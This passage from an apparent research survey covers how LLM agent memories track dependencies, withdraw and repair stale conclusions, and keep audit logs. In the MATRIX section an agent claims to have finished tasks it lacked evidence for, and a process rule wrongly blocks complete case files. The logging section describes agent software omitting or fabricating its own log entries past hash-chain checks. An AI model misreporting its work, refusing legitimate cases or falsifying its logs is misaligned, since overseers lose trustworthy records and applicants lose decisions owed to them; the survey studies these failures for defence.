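When dependencies and verdicts were in separate sessions, A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether, with rates of 2% to 3%, because the agent using them checked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues recommend checking nearly everything for any agent that has incomplete links and must not make even one bad publication.

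Tether also needs a capable model to write the records. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both the writer and the agent, Tether reduced unsafe publications downstream only from 78% to 30%. About half of the remaining errors involved a missing link, and the other half involved an unrecorded failure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna. Tether was also less safe than plain facts for objects that had themselves failed. The agent published 24% of these objects with Tether and 9% with plain facts. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a more capable writer, the agent published 0.6% of the objects with a failure upstream when using Tether and 20% when using plain facts.

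### A replay of real security advisories

Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 advisories about vulnerabilities in software written in Go. They used 16 real libraries whose dependency files required a vulnerable version of another module, and added invented services that used those libraries. Tether's writer captured 332 of the 334 links between versions in the test.

When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, the agent still published 62% of the affected objects downstream with the plain fact memory, but none with Tether.

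When the user mentioned the advisory while asking for something else, both memories usually did not record that the vulnerable versions had failed. The advisory gave only a range of affected versions, so the writer had to work out which stored versions fell within it. With either memory, the agent then published about two-thirds of the vulnerable versions themselves. Tether still prevented every unsafe publication downstream, but only because the store already contained a newer, fixed version of each module. Without those fixed versions, it prevented 54%. Tether can therefore lack crucial information even when its links are almost perfect.

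Under the replay's strict standard, a library fails if it requires an affected version, even if it never runs the vulnerable code, so some of the "unsafe" publications might have been harmless in practice.

### Replaced, doubtful and historical records

Tether marks every withdrawn verdict as unsettled, but an outdated record may still correctly answer a question about the past. *PACMI* therefore uses four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. In its example, an agent learns that a hotel is sold out. The old record becomes superseded, a claim it supported needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. The original text stays in the store, and the agent's search favours different states for questions about the present and the past.

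*PACMI* made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative, which was modelled on A-Mem. *PACMI* answered all the questions about the past correctly, while a method that rewrote old records in place answered 42% of them correctly.

This is weak evidence for following dependencies, as the paper acknowledges. *PACMI* got its links from the benchmark's annotations instead of having to find them, and the alternatives had no such graph. Every case also had the same two-step chain, so the correct states followed directly from the graph. When the researchers stopped changes from spreading along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old records, and the agent's search returned five items at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway.

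A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question made much more difference. Without it, errors on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption rose from 3 to 50.

### When nobody states the dependency

People often leave dependencies unstated and expect others to infer them by common sense. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. It contains 400 such cases. In half, the new information concerns the same subject as the old, such as a new lease in another city, and in the other half it affects the old belief indirectly, as the broken leg does.

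The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. Its results depended heavily on how the question was put:

| Question | Same subject | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Asks for help without mentioning the old belief | 71% | 55% |
| Takes the old belief for granted | 30% | 14% |

When asked directly, the model could often tell that a belief was out of date, but it still drew up a maintenance plan for a bicycle the user could no longer ride. An agent that passes a direct test of its memory may therefore still act on outdated conclusions.

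Four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10% with GPT-4o mini. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search returned the outdated record in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those records as needing an update. Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, prompts a model when new evidence arrives to decide which older beliefs to keep, replace or retire, including beliefs about other parts of the user's life. It scored 68.0% with GPT-4o mini.

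Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who lives in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user might be travelling, so asking would be safer than silently replacing the address.

Checking memory whenever new information arrives takes a lot of computation, so *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits until an agent returns to a team whose plans changed while it was away. A model first lists later events that might undermine each of the agent's records, then examines each pair of record and event more closely. In tests based on *STALE*'s indirect cases, TRACE beat the best simpler policy by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the model. It brought no consistent gain on another benchmark where updates explicitly replaced old facts, because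 ordinary memories already handled those updates.

CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE on a subset of the indirect cases (80.6% versus 58.9%) but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE also did worse after longer absences, with its score falling from 73% to 43% between the early and late cases in that subset.

### Testing whether a link is real

A model that guesses at unstated dependencies may link items that merely concern the same topic. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with StateGraph, which asks a model, for each possible link, whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the conclusion would fail, and weak if the premise contributes but the conclusion would still hold without it. This resembles an ablation test, but the model only predicts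 the effect of removing the premise, and the step isn't rerun.

Unlike Tether, StateGraph looks for other support before withdrawing a conclusion, so it could keep the conclusion about batch 7 because the certificate supports it. But its rules could leave the approval of pump P in force even after the findings from both the lab report and the certificate fail. If the model is given the two findings together, it should grade both links to c1 as weak, because either finding is enough to support c1. If both later fail, StateGraph marks c1 as uncertain, but weak links don't pass changes any further.

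The accompanying benchmark, StateChangeBench, has 50 cases. Its main score is an F1 for finding the conclusions that a change invalidates indirectly:

| System | One step away | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Graphiti | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A-Mem | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| CUPMem | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| StateGraph | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

StateGraph wrongly invalidated 5.2% of the items that should have stayed valid. This rate rose to 19% when it did not test each link, and to 21% when it did not search for other support. As with RECON's case files, finding the links was the harder part, and StateGraph's candidate search found only 62.5% of the correct ones. People also found the links hard to classify, with two annotators agreeing only moderately on the type of dependency.

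These results are preliminary. There are only 10 to 15 cases at each distance, the researchers didn't test for statistical significance, and they no longer have a record of how many times they ran each system. Tether, *PACMI* and StateGraph also share a lead author, Yiqi Wang, and each did best on a benchmark its own team wrote. On *STALE*, which other researchers wrote, StateGraph scored 52.0% and its team's version of CUPMem scored 51.7%.

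## After a conclusion is withdrawn, can the pipeline produce the right new one?

A pipeline that withdraws a conclusion usually needs a new one to replace it. In a build system or a Datalog engine this is easy, because rerunning a deterministic rule on the current inputs gives the right result by definition. A language model can rerun a step on the right inputs and still get a wrong answer, so finding the affected conclusions helps only if the model can then derive the correct new ones.

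### Separating detection from repair

MemShift, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues that includes the list of important contacts, measures the two steps separately. Each test world covers twelve months of an invented person's life, with about 1,500 to 1,650 events across e-mail, chat, calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. A memory system derives 48 items from these records. Six are *definition items*, such as important contacts, close friends and overdue tasks, which the system computes using the person's own definitions. The other 42 are facts stated in the records, such as a friend's employer or a task's due date.

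A program decides what happens in each world and works out the correct answers before it writes any text, so the scoring needs no judge model. At the end of month nine, the benchmark introduces one of five changes:

| Change | What happens | Do correct values change? |
|---|---|---|
| Source revision | New events alter some records, such as a moved meeting | Yes |
| Deletion | Some records disappear | Yes, the system should now give no value |
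| Redefinition | The person changes what a term such as "important" means, and the records stay the same | Yes |
| Writer switch | A different model takes over deriving the items | No |
| Export | The memory moves to another product | No |

For the first three, the program continues a copy of the world that differs only in that change. Xu and colleagues question the system one, two, four and eight weeks later.

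They also built a reference memory with detection they could switch on and off. With detection on, each item has a *key* that records the state of its inputs. When the inputs no longer match the key, the system invalidates the item and derives it again. With detection off, the system never invalidates anything, but it may still derive a new value when new records arrive.

### What is detecting a change worth?

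Three numbers determine how many of the changed items the system gets right:

Update = (1 − m)r + ma

Here m is the share of changed items that the system failed to invalidate, r is the share of correct answers among the changed items it invalidated and derived again, and a is the share of correct answers among those it missed. The system scores a if it misses every change (m = 1) and r if it catches every change (m = 0), so catching all the changes instead of none changes the score by r − a.

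For definition items after a redefinition, with Qwen3.5-9B as the model, the numbers were:

| Method of repair | Score without detection (a) | Score with detection (r) | Value of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model derives the value again | 7.5% | 6.7% | −0.8 points |
| A program calculates the value exactly | 61.8% | 100% | +38.2 points |

When the model did the repairs, a system that missed every change scored about the same as one that caught nearly all of them. The exact program scored 61.8% even without change detection, because newly arrived records often made the system calculate a new value anyway.

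The exact program runs the same calculation that produced the reference answers, so it sets an upper limit on repair and isn't a practical alternative. Detection was also crude in this comparison, because the invalidation key counted the events in each source, such as the calendar, and almost every source received new events between rounds of questions. The system therefore invalidated more than 99% of the unchanged items too, which amounts to recomputing everything on a schedule. With a key built from the true dependencies, it invalidated far fewer unchanged items, and detection still helped much more on definition items when the repair was exact.

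### Why the models derived wrong values

After a source revision, Qwen3.5-9B derived 89% of the changed facts correctly but only 16% of the changed definition items. Xu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and none derived more than 25% of the changed definition items correctly after any of the three changes to the world, while exact recomputation got at least 91% right.

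A model might fail because it lacks some of the evidence or because it can't do the calculation. The models saw only a selection of about 6,000 tokens of records. For overdue tasks, this always included every relevant record, but for close friends it never did. Xu and colleagues therefore gave two models all the relevant records:

| Model | Correct from the selection | Correct from every record |
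|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 91.8% |

Claude's main problem had been missing evidence. When given every record, it came close to the 97.3% that exact recomputation achieved on the same items. Qwen couldn't do the calculation even with every record. However, reading every record takes up to 44,357 tokens for a single value.

A less demanding option is to have the model write a program once and run it after each change. Qwen received the one-sentence definition and the names of the record fields, and wrote one program for each version of a definition. After a source revision, the programs scored 57 percentage points higher on changed definition items than Qwen's own derivations, compared with 83 points for exact recomputation. A model that can't reliably apply a definition to hundreds of records can often still write it as code.

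Showing Qwen the error messages from failed programs didn't repair any more items, because most of the remaining errors were wrong values, not crashes. After a deletion, the programs scored 15 points lower than the model on ordinary facts, mainly because they returned values for records that no longer existed. A repair program should therefore check that its source still exists.

The best fix for an existing product depends on which step fails and for which items. The version of Mem0 that Xu and colleagues tested never updated or deleted a memory. Running a program at question time raised its score on redefined items by 64 points. After a deletion, the simpler fix of invalidating memories whose source record was gone raised its score on ordinary facts by 36 points.

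The worlds are synthetic, and each definition is a one-sentence rule over structured fields. Real definitions will often be vaguer and harder to turn into code. The main results held in 20 new worlds, and detection and exact repair also reinforced each other with 18 other definitions.

### Records that arrive after the conclusion

A narrower key tracks only the definition and the records that the model cited. It caught every change caused directly by a redefinition but missed many later changes. Overall, it missed 16.9% of changes for source revisions and 32.4% for redefinitions. Most of the misses involved records that arrived after the model derived the item, or older records that had dropped out of a time window. For example, someone who attends several new meetings may become an important contact, but the model had no reason to cite them when it wrote the list. The recall notice for pump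 P causes the same problem because it is in the dependency set but not the read set.

This key missed some definition items after a source revision. Forcing a new derivation would have raised accuracy on those items by 95 points with exact recomputation, but by less than 3 with Qwen.

A conclusion can also go out of date when no record changes, as when a task becomes overdue because its due date passes. The broader key doesn't track time, which caused five of the six errors that the best version of the reference memory made on changed definition items. Enzyme, the Databricks engine that Yadav and colleagues describe, does account for time. To update a table of orders from the last 30 days, it compares the date of the previous refresh with today's date, removes the orders that have left the window, adds any that have entered it, and then applies the ordinary changes. An agent's memory could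 handle overdue tasks in the same way.

The keys also have to move with the memory. When Xu and colleagues exported the reference memory with its keys, the importing system performed as well as the original. Without the keys, it detected no later changes. Switching to a different model did less harm. At least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct in the three main tests, and 32 of the 41 answers that became wrong were for definition items.

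### Refreshing a column that a model fills in

According to Yadav and colleagues, functions that call an AI model are popular with data engineers. A manufacturer might use one to fill a "verdict" column in a table of lab reports. If a report changes, only its row should need a new verdict, but if the prompt or model changes, every existing verdict comes from the old prompt or model.

Incremental updates are harder to get right here because the usual methods assume the engine can reconstruct an old output from the old input. In Yadav and colleagues' example, a query gives each row a random number and keeps the row if the number is above 0.5. When someone deletes a row from the source, the engine generates the number again to decide whether to remove the row from the result. If the new number is below 0.5, the deleted row stays in the result.

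A model's verdict can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a second table counts the reports marked "passed", and the laboratory withdraws one of them. If the engine asks the model to judge the withdrawn report again and gets "unclear", the count doesn't fall. To avoid this, the pipeline can store each verdict with its row and subtract the stored verdict when the row is withdrawn.

Enzyme rewrites some non-deterministic functions so that they give repeatable results and handles others with special logic. Yadav and colleagues list AI functions among those that need special logic. If a user writes a non-deterministic function that Enzyme can't handle, Enzyme recomputes the whole table. For a column of model verdicts, that would mean paying for a model call on every row, and verdicts might change even on reports that hadn't been edited.

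Enzyme detects a changed rule by computing a fingerprint of the table's definition, including the code of any Python functions and the libraries they call. For a verdict column, the fingerprint should also cover the prompt, the settings and the model version. It would still stay the same if a provider updated the model without changing its name.

In Yadav and colleagues' benchmark, incremental refresh was substantially faster than full recomputation for six of eight tables. It did badly on a table of prospective customers that recorded when each customer last appeared in the data. More than 95% of the customers reappeared in each batch, so nearly every row changed. A pipeline that stores a "last checked" date inside each conclusion would have the same problem.

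The method that takes the least compute for one table can also be the wrong choice for the whole pipeline. Enzyme may update a table incrementally even when recomputing it in full would take less compute, because the incremental update produces a shorter list of changes for later tables to process.

### Repairing work that used a false memory

An agent may use a false memory in a plan, act on the plan, answer the user and store new memories based on the result. Deleting the original memory leaves all of these in place. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose *dependency-guided rollback*, which starts after someone has identified the faulty memories:

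1. Software builds a dependency graph from the agent's log.
2. It follows the links forward from each faulty memory. A step that merely happened later doesn't count as affected.
3. It keeps any affected claim or plan that also cites a source the fault didn't reach.
4. It deletes the faulty memories and invalidates the affected steps that lack such support.
5. It reruns the invalid steps that could influence the final answer, in their original order, and generates a new answer.

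The main test had 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, with GPT-4o as the agent. The faulty memories were planted, out of date, attached to the wrong user or distorted by a summary. Wang and colleagues compared their method with one in which a language model decides what to repair. They also asked the last question again, using the repaired memory, to see whether the error came back:

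| Method | Right answer after the repair | Of those, error came back | Right both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| A language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Rollback, but rerunning every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Rollback initially gave more right answers than the language-model method and used 41.8% fewer model calls, but fewer of its repairs lasted if we combine the first two columns. The error returned most often with out-of-date memories, in 78% of the cases that rollback had initially repaired. Rerunning every step gave the most lasting repairs but took about four times as many calls. A user who needs one corrected answer may prefer rollback, while a company that will keep using the memory for months may find rerunning every step worth the money.

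The check for independent support in step 3 is lenient because it keeps a claim if a single unaffected source supports even part of it. In Wang and colleagues' example, a travel plan with a destination and a budget survives if one sound source supports the destination. In the pump example, the check would keep c2 even if the lab report and the certificate were both false, because c2 also cites the parts list. When Wang and colleagues removed the check, recovery rose slightly, to 88.0%, but the method used 14% more model calls and lost 1.4% of the sound memories.

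The experiment provides little evidence about repairing stored conclusions. The agent had derived 143 memories from faulty ones, so they might have needed withdrawal. The check kept 141 of them, and the method withdrew none. On 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, the method was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the next best method. All these figures come from a single run of each method.

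### Withdrawing before rebuilding

Another agent may read an old conclusion while it is being repaired. To prevent this, the system in *MEMOREPAIR* first withdraws everything derived from the invalid source. It then rebuilds what it can, and returns an item to service only if the new version and every repaired item it depends on pass validation. Without the initial withdrawal, repairs took about half as long, but every affected item stayed available during the repair.

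The system recalculates deterministic items, asks a model to rewrite summaries and procedures, and removes items that no longer have enough support. Since repairs cost money, it also chooses which ones to attempt. It gives each repair a value and a cost, and looks for the set with the highest total of:

value − λ × cost

The number λ sets the weight given to cost. When the system chooses a repair, it must also choose any repairs that the first one depends on. Suppose that re-checking batch 7 has a value of 1 and a weighted cost of 2, a net loss of 1, and that redoing the verdict on each pump containing its steel would then bring a net gain of 0.5. With one pump, the total is −0.5, so the system leaves both conclusions withdrawn. With three pumps, the total is +0.5, so it repairs the conclusions about the batch and all three pumps. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set of repairs exactly.

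In tests on two collections of agent histories, this selection made 91% to 94% as many repairs as attempting everything, while using 57% to 76% of the resources. However, even attempting everything restored only 5.5% to 48.8% of the items for which the system had a repair method. The figure was lowest after deletions in one collection, because many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. A company that adopts this policy will probably be unable to restore much of what it withdraws.

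Validation also had to test more than the format. A format check alone accepted 89% of the faulty replacements, and a check of only performance on old tasks accepted 30%, while the full set of checks accepted none.

After a repair, the method left no affected items in service, while six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of them. The method's rule guarantees this result if the record contains every link. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. If one link is missing, the method can miss every item that depends on the source only through that link. Real records may have far larger gaps, as Tether's did when users stated a dependency in one session and asked for verification in another.

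### Limiting and checking a model's edits

A dependency graph can also limit which stored items a model may change. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, tested this on six sets of linked projects. After each of two changes to the sources, a model could edit either every item or only those that the graph linked to the change. It then reviewed its own work. The table shows the average share of items that were wrong at the end:

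| Model | Could edit everything | Could edit only linked items |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 2.8% |

Limiting which items the model could edit helped DeepSeek, which otherwise damaged items that were already correct, but hurt GLM, which made no lasting mistakes when it could edit everything. In one of the six sets, the graph lacked four links, so the model initially couldn't edit two outdated items. The limit didn't save tokens. DeepSeek used about 94,000 tokens with the limit, including those used to build the graph, and 91,000 without it.

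The system also has to decide which edits to accept, and checking that a new value agrees with the values it depends on isn't enough. Suppose a retest shows that batch 7 is not sound, but the memory still contains the old verdict, "batch 7 is sound", and a correct note to order replacement steel. If the model changes the note to "no replacement needed" and leaves the verdict unchanged, the edit passes the check because the note agrees with the verdict, but both are wrong.

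A safer rule accepts an edit only if everything it depends on has also passed its check. Lin and colleagues compared acceptance rules on 130 edits that DeepSeek had proposed. Accepting every proposal introduced new errors in 13 cases, and checking each item only against its immediate inputs did so in five. Neither the safer rule nor a rule that rejected the whole proposal if any part failed introduced any, but the safer rule improved the memory in 67 cases, compared with 48 for the all-or-nothing rule. The safer rule can also delay correct updates. It blocked some of GLM's, although none of GLM's 114 proposals introduced errors.

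These projects followed deterministic rules, so the checks could be exact. In a related test, running the rules as code left no errors and needed no model calls.

### What the pipeline cannot undo

A pipeline can withdraw c2 from its own records, but it can't recall an e-mail telling a customer that pump P is acceptable. Wang and colleagues state that rollback can't undo irreversible effects outside the system. Rerunning the step can also send a second message or place a second order, so their method may repeat an outside action only if the tool can be reset, can safely run twice or offers a compensating action, such as cancelling the order. The method also leaves the agent's earlier answers in the conversation unchanged, even if the fault affected them, so someone else has to correct what the user was told.

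A pipeline can prepare for this by recording its outside actions in the dependency graph. Withdrawing c2 would then produce a list of the messages and shipments that relied on it, and a person could decide whether to send a correction or recall the pump. If an action is irreversible, it is safer to re-check the conclusion first.

Training a model on a conclusion also spreads it beyond the stored records. *MEMOREPAIR* tested withdrawal with a fine-tuned model. Withdrawing the stored items stopped the system from using them, but the model scored 12.5% on a measure of how well it suppressed the deleted material. Adding a method to adjust the model's weights raised the score to 86.4%. Retraining the model without the material reached 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as the adjustment.

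## What can an auditor or an affected person learn from such a record?

Repairing a conclusion doesn't explain how the pipeline came to rely on it. Suppose pump P breaks down two years after the pipeline approved it, and an auditor investigates. Each of the auditor's questions needs a different part of the record:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Which sources did c2 rest on? | The read set, any tested links, and a copy of each document as it then stood |
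| Which version of the rule applied? | The full prompt, the model version and the settings |
| Who approved it? | An entry naming the person, what they approved and when |
| What else did the same error affect? | The links leading forwards from the faulty item, and the list of outside actions |
| Has anyone changed the record since? | Hashes and signatures |

An auditor can't answer the third question from a log of model calls, so someone has to record approvals as separate events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that records them this way. Its entries include identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can list every approval for one production system, or every event that involved a particular model between two dates. Approving a rule is also different from approving a result, since the engineer who approved the prompt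 for r3 may never have seen the verdict on pump P.

The answer to the fourth question depends on where the error is. A wrong lab report affects only batch 7 and the pumps that contain its steel, while a faulty prompt may affect every batch.

### Checking names in police records

Checking a conclusion against its source can take a lot of reading. In the Police Records Access project, journalists and legal organisations are building a statewide database of police use of force in California. Lin and colleagues, who work on the project, describe using a language model to extract the names of officers who used force from a case file. Their example file has 35 pages, and the project has more than 3,500 cases with over 1.5 million pages. A wrong name could lead to a false accusation against an officer, so the journalists often read whole documents to check the model's answers.

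An engineer on the project first wrote a keyword search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain". The search made reviewing about seven times faster, but it missed some relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones. BLIP returns a small extract from which the model gives the same answer, and the reader can start with that extract.

Lin and colleagues estimated the saving on five document collections other than the police files. They calculated how much of each document a person would have to read, assuming they would read the whole document if the extract didn't reproduce the answer. The share was 3% to 12% with BLIP, 26% to 36% when GPT-4o named its own sources, and 32% to 61% with the top tenth of the text by similarity. They didn't time anyone for this estimate. It also assumes that a reader can stop at the extract, which isn't always safe. A journalist who reads only the extract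 can catch a false name but may miss an officer the model overlooked, because the extract may support the name the model gave and leave out the other officer.

In Lin and colleagues' small study of how people check answers, eight participants answered questions about four documents with BLIP's extracts, with passages chosen by similarity, or with no evidence. Without evidence, they typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. They gave BLIP's extracts their lowest usefulness rating on the police report, 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the similar passages. They judged that the extracts for that report had the right amount of information 75% of the time, compared with 38% for the similar passages.

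These ratings measure how useful the evidence seemed, so we can't tell from the study whether the extracts helped participants accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones.

People may trust extracts when they shouldn't. One participant said that evidence felt more trustworthy when its keywords matched the question and the answer. An irrelevant passage can also have matching keywords, like the reference-list entry that happened to contain the right year. BLIP returns extracts for wrong answers too, so a more informative study would include some wrong answers and count how many of them people accept with and without the extracts.

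### Right decisions on the wrong grounds

An auditor may also find that the system cited the wrong grounds for a correct decision. Salas (2026) argues in *Correct Is Not Governed* that organisations should measure separately whether a decision is correct and whether its grounds are. Salas calls work *governed* if it meets three conditions. Its decisions must rest on accepted facts and on rules that are in force and apply to the case. Independent evidence, not just the agent's word, must show that each task is complete. After a rule or fact changes, the record must show which earlier work the change affected.

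To state the first condition formally, let G be the set of records that are in force, have authority and apply to the case, and let C be the set the system cites as its grounds. C must be a subset of G, and it must equal G if the decision needs all of G.

A correct decision based on the wrong grounds can still do harm later. Suppose the pipeline approves pump P by citing a draft safety standard that happens to agree with the one in force. If the company then changes the standard in force, the pipeline doesn't re-check the pump, because the record doesn't link that standard to the approval. If the company abandons the draft, the pipeline withdraws an approval that is still sound.

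Salas built MATRIX, ordinary software that surrounds a language model and stores versioned rules and facts, evidence that tasks are complete, and the links between them. The first experiment used five invented company decisions, each run three times. A plain pipeline searched the company's records, chose an action and cited its grounds. It chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited records that didn't govern the decision, despite instructions to reject drafts, research notes and narrow exceptions.

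All six errors came from the same two decisions, a harmless change to the look of an internal tool and an unresolved proposal to use biometric data. No record governed either decision, so the correct list of citations was empty. MATRIX made no such errors when it checked the records only for decisions the model had flagged as needing a policy. It avoided the error on the harmless change by never searching the records. When MATRIX checked every decision, it cited an irrelevant exception in two runs. It also needed more model calls, 36 or 41 in total compared with 30. Salas acknowledges that a plain pipeline with a separate citation checker might do as well.

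In the second experiment, approving a new supplier required six tasks. The agent claimed to have finished all six, but its claim about a data-processing agreement lacked the required evidence. The plain pipeline accepted the claim and closed the case in all three runs, although the model had reviewed its own plan beforehand. MATRIX kept the case open each time. In a follow-up, it requested the missing evidence, received a countersigned agreement and then closed the case.

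In the third experiment, a privacy rule changed after the agent had finished the work. Both systems updated everything, but the plain one repeated all six tasks in each run, while MATRIX repeated only the task the change affected.

Salas wrote the scenarios, the rules and the software, and the software's design largely guarantees the second and third results. But the experiments show that two systems can make the same decisions and leave an auditor with very different records.

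Salas's last experiment supports the objection that rules about process can reject sound work. MATRIX can refuse to decide a case if the case file lacks a required kind of document. This rule had wrongly blocked none of 120 runs on complete files that Salas had written. Salas then tried it on 30 new files written by language models working in separate roles. Other models reviewed the files without seeing the rule and judged 23 incomplete and seven complete. The rule blocked all 30, including the seven judged complete. After a revision, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete files in a larger set.

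A wrongly blocked file can do as much harm as a wrong decision to someone waiting for a permit or a payment. An organisation that adopts such rules should therefore test them on complete files written by other people, and record each time a rule blocks a file that a reviewer finds acceptable.

### Can an auditor trust the log?

The person who keeps a log may have a reason to change it after something goes wrong. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. In the version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, three entries about the pump would have these hashes:

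```
h1 = H("lab report received", "GENESIS")
h2 = H("c1: batch 7 is sound", h1)
h3 = H("c2: pump P is acceptable", h2)
```

The word "GENESIS" is a fixed starting value. If someone edits the first entry, its content no longer matches its hash, h1. If they also replace h1, then h2 no longer matches, and so on down the chain. A checking program recalculates the hashes in order and reports the position of the first mismatch.

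Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last few entries. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. The auditor then checks that the log still leads to that hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this by publishing hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. A digital signature adds evidence of who submitted an entry, if nobody else has the signing key.

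This protection adds little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a hash-chained log that added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A run with a thousand recorded events would produce about half a megabyte of log entries, not counting the documents and answers, which are stored separately.

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the outside party received the hash, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the laboratory tested the wrong batch, the entry containing its report will still have a valid hash, and so will an entry containing a model's false account of its own sources.

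The hash chain also does not show that the log is complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

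*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also proves that signing a log's entries can't show that none are missing. Suppose a company claims that its agent never e-mailed customer data to outsiders. The signed entries could be the same whether the claim is true or the agent sent the data and its software left the e-mail out of the log, so an auditor can't tell from the entries which happened. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would show any such e-mail, for example from a mail server that the agent's software can't edit.

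### What European law requires

The European Union's *AI Act* sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

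Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

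None of these duties has much practical effect yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

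The postponement covers the definition of a high-risk system but not Article 86. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the proposed amendments, explains that Article 86 may formally apply already, but nobody can yet use the right it grants because no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

Even when these articles take full effect, they will require much less than the records described in earlier sections. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who should write them. Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains, independent logs or dependency links. A log could probably comply without showing which document changed a model's answer.

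Article 86 entitles the person to an explanation, but not to see the log or have the decision rerun. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications and rejects someone for lacking a safety certificate. The company might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that the model screened the application and that the missing certificate was the main reason for the rejection. A full record could show that the applicant did submit the certificate but the pipeline's search failed to return it, which would give the applicant a much better basis for an appeal.

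### Keeping records and deleting personal data

A more detailed record is likely to hold more personal data. The job applicant's record might include a CV, references and a model's conclusions about the applicant's health. European data-protection law gives people a right to have such data erased in many circumstances, and the 2026 amendments confirm that this law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. The right has exceptions, including for data that another law requires an organisation to keep. A company may therefore have to keep a log for a period and then delete personal data from it.

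The amendments also strengthen the case for keeping records, because they let the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, order a company to retain data and documents needed to assess whether it complies with the law. This power covers only systems that the office supervises directly, such as those whose developer also made the general-purpose model they are built on.

Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an entry looks the same as tampering with it. One solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends a design in which most log fields contain only identifiers, labels and hashes, and each entry points to content in a separate store. The company can then delete a CV from the store without breaking the chain.

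A hash can still reveal short or predictable content. If an entry contains the hash of "applicant 4417: rejected", anyone can hash the few possible verdicts and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret and deletes it along with the content.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event and can disclose events to an auditor one at a time, so an auditor could examine the rejected application without reading everyone else's. If each event has its own key, the company can also make an event unreadable by destroying its key. However, someone has to decide which events the auditor sees, and a company might withhold embarrassing ones. The auditor can still see from the chain that other entries exist, but not what they contain.

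After a company deletes evidence, an auditor can still confirm that an event took place and that nobody has edited its entry, but can't read the evidence or rerun the step. The remaining links may also reveal private information about a person, such as a link from a rejected application to a deleted letter from a cancer clinic. Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy among the open problems in their survey of agent provenance.

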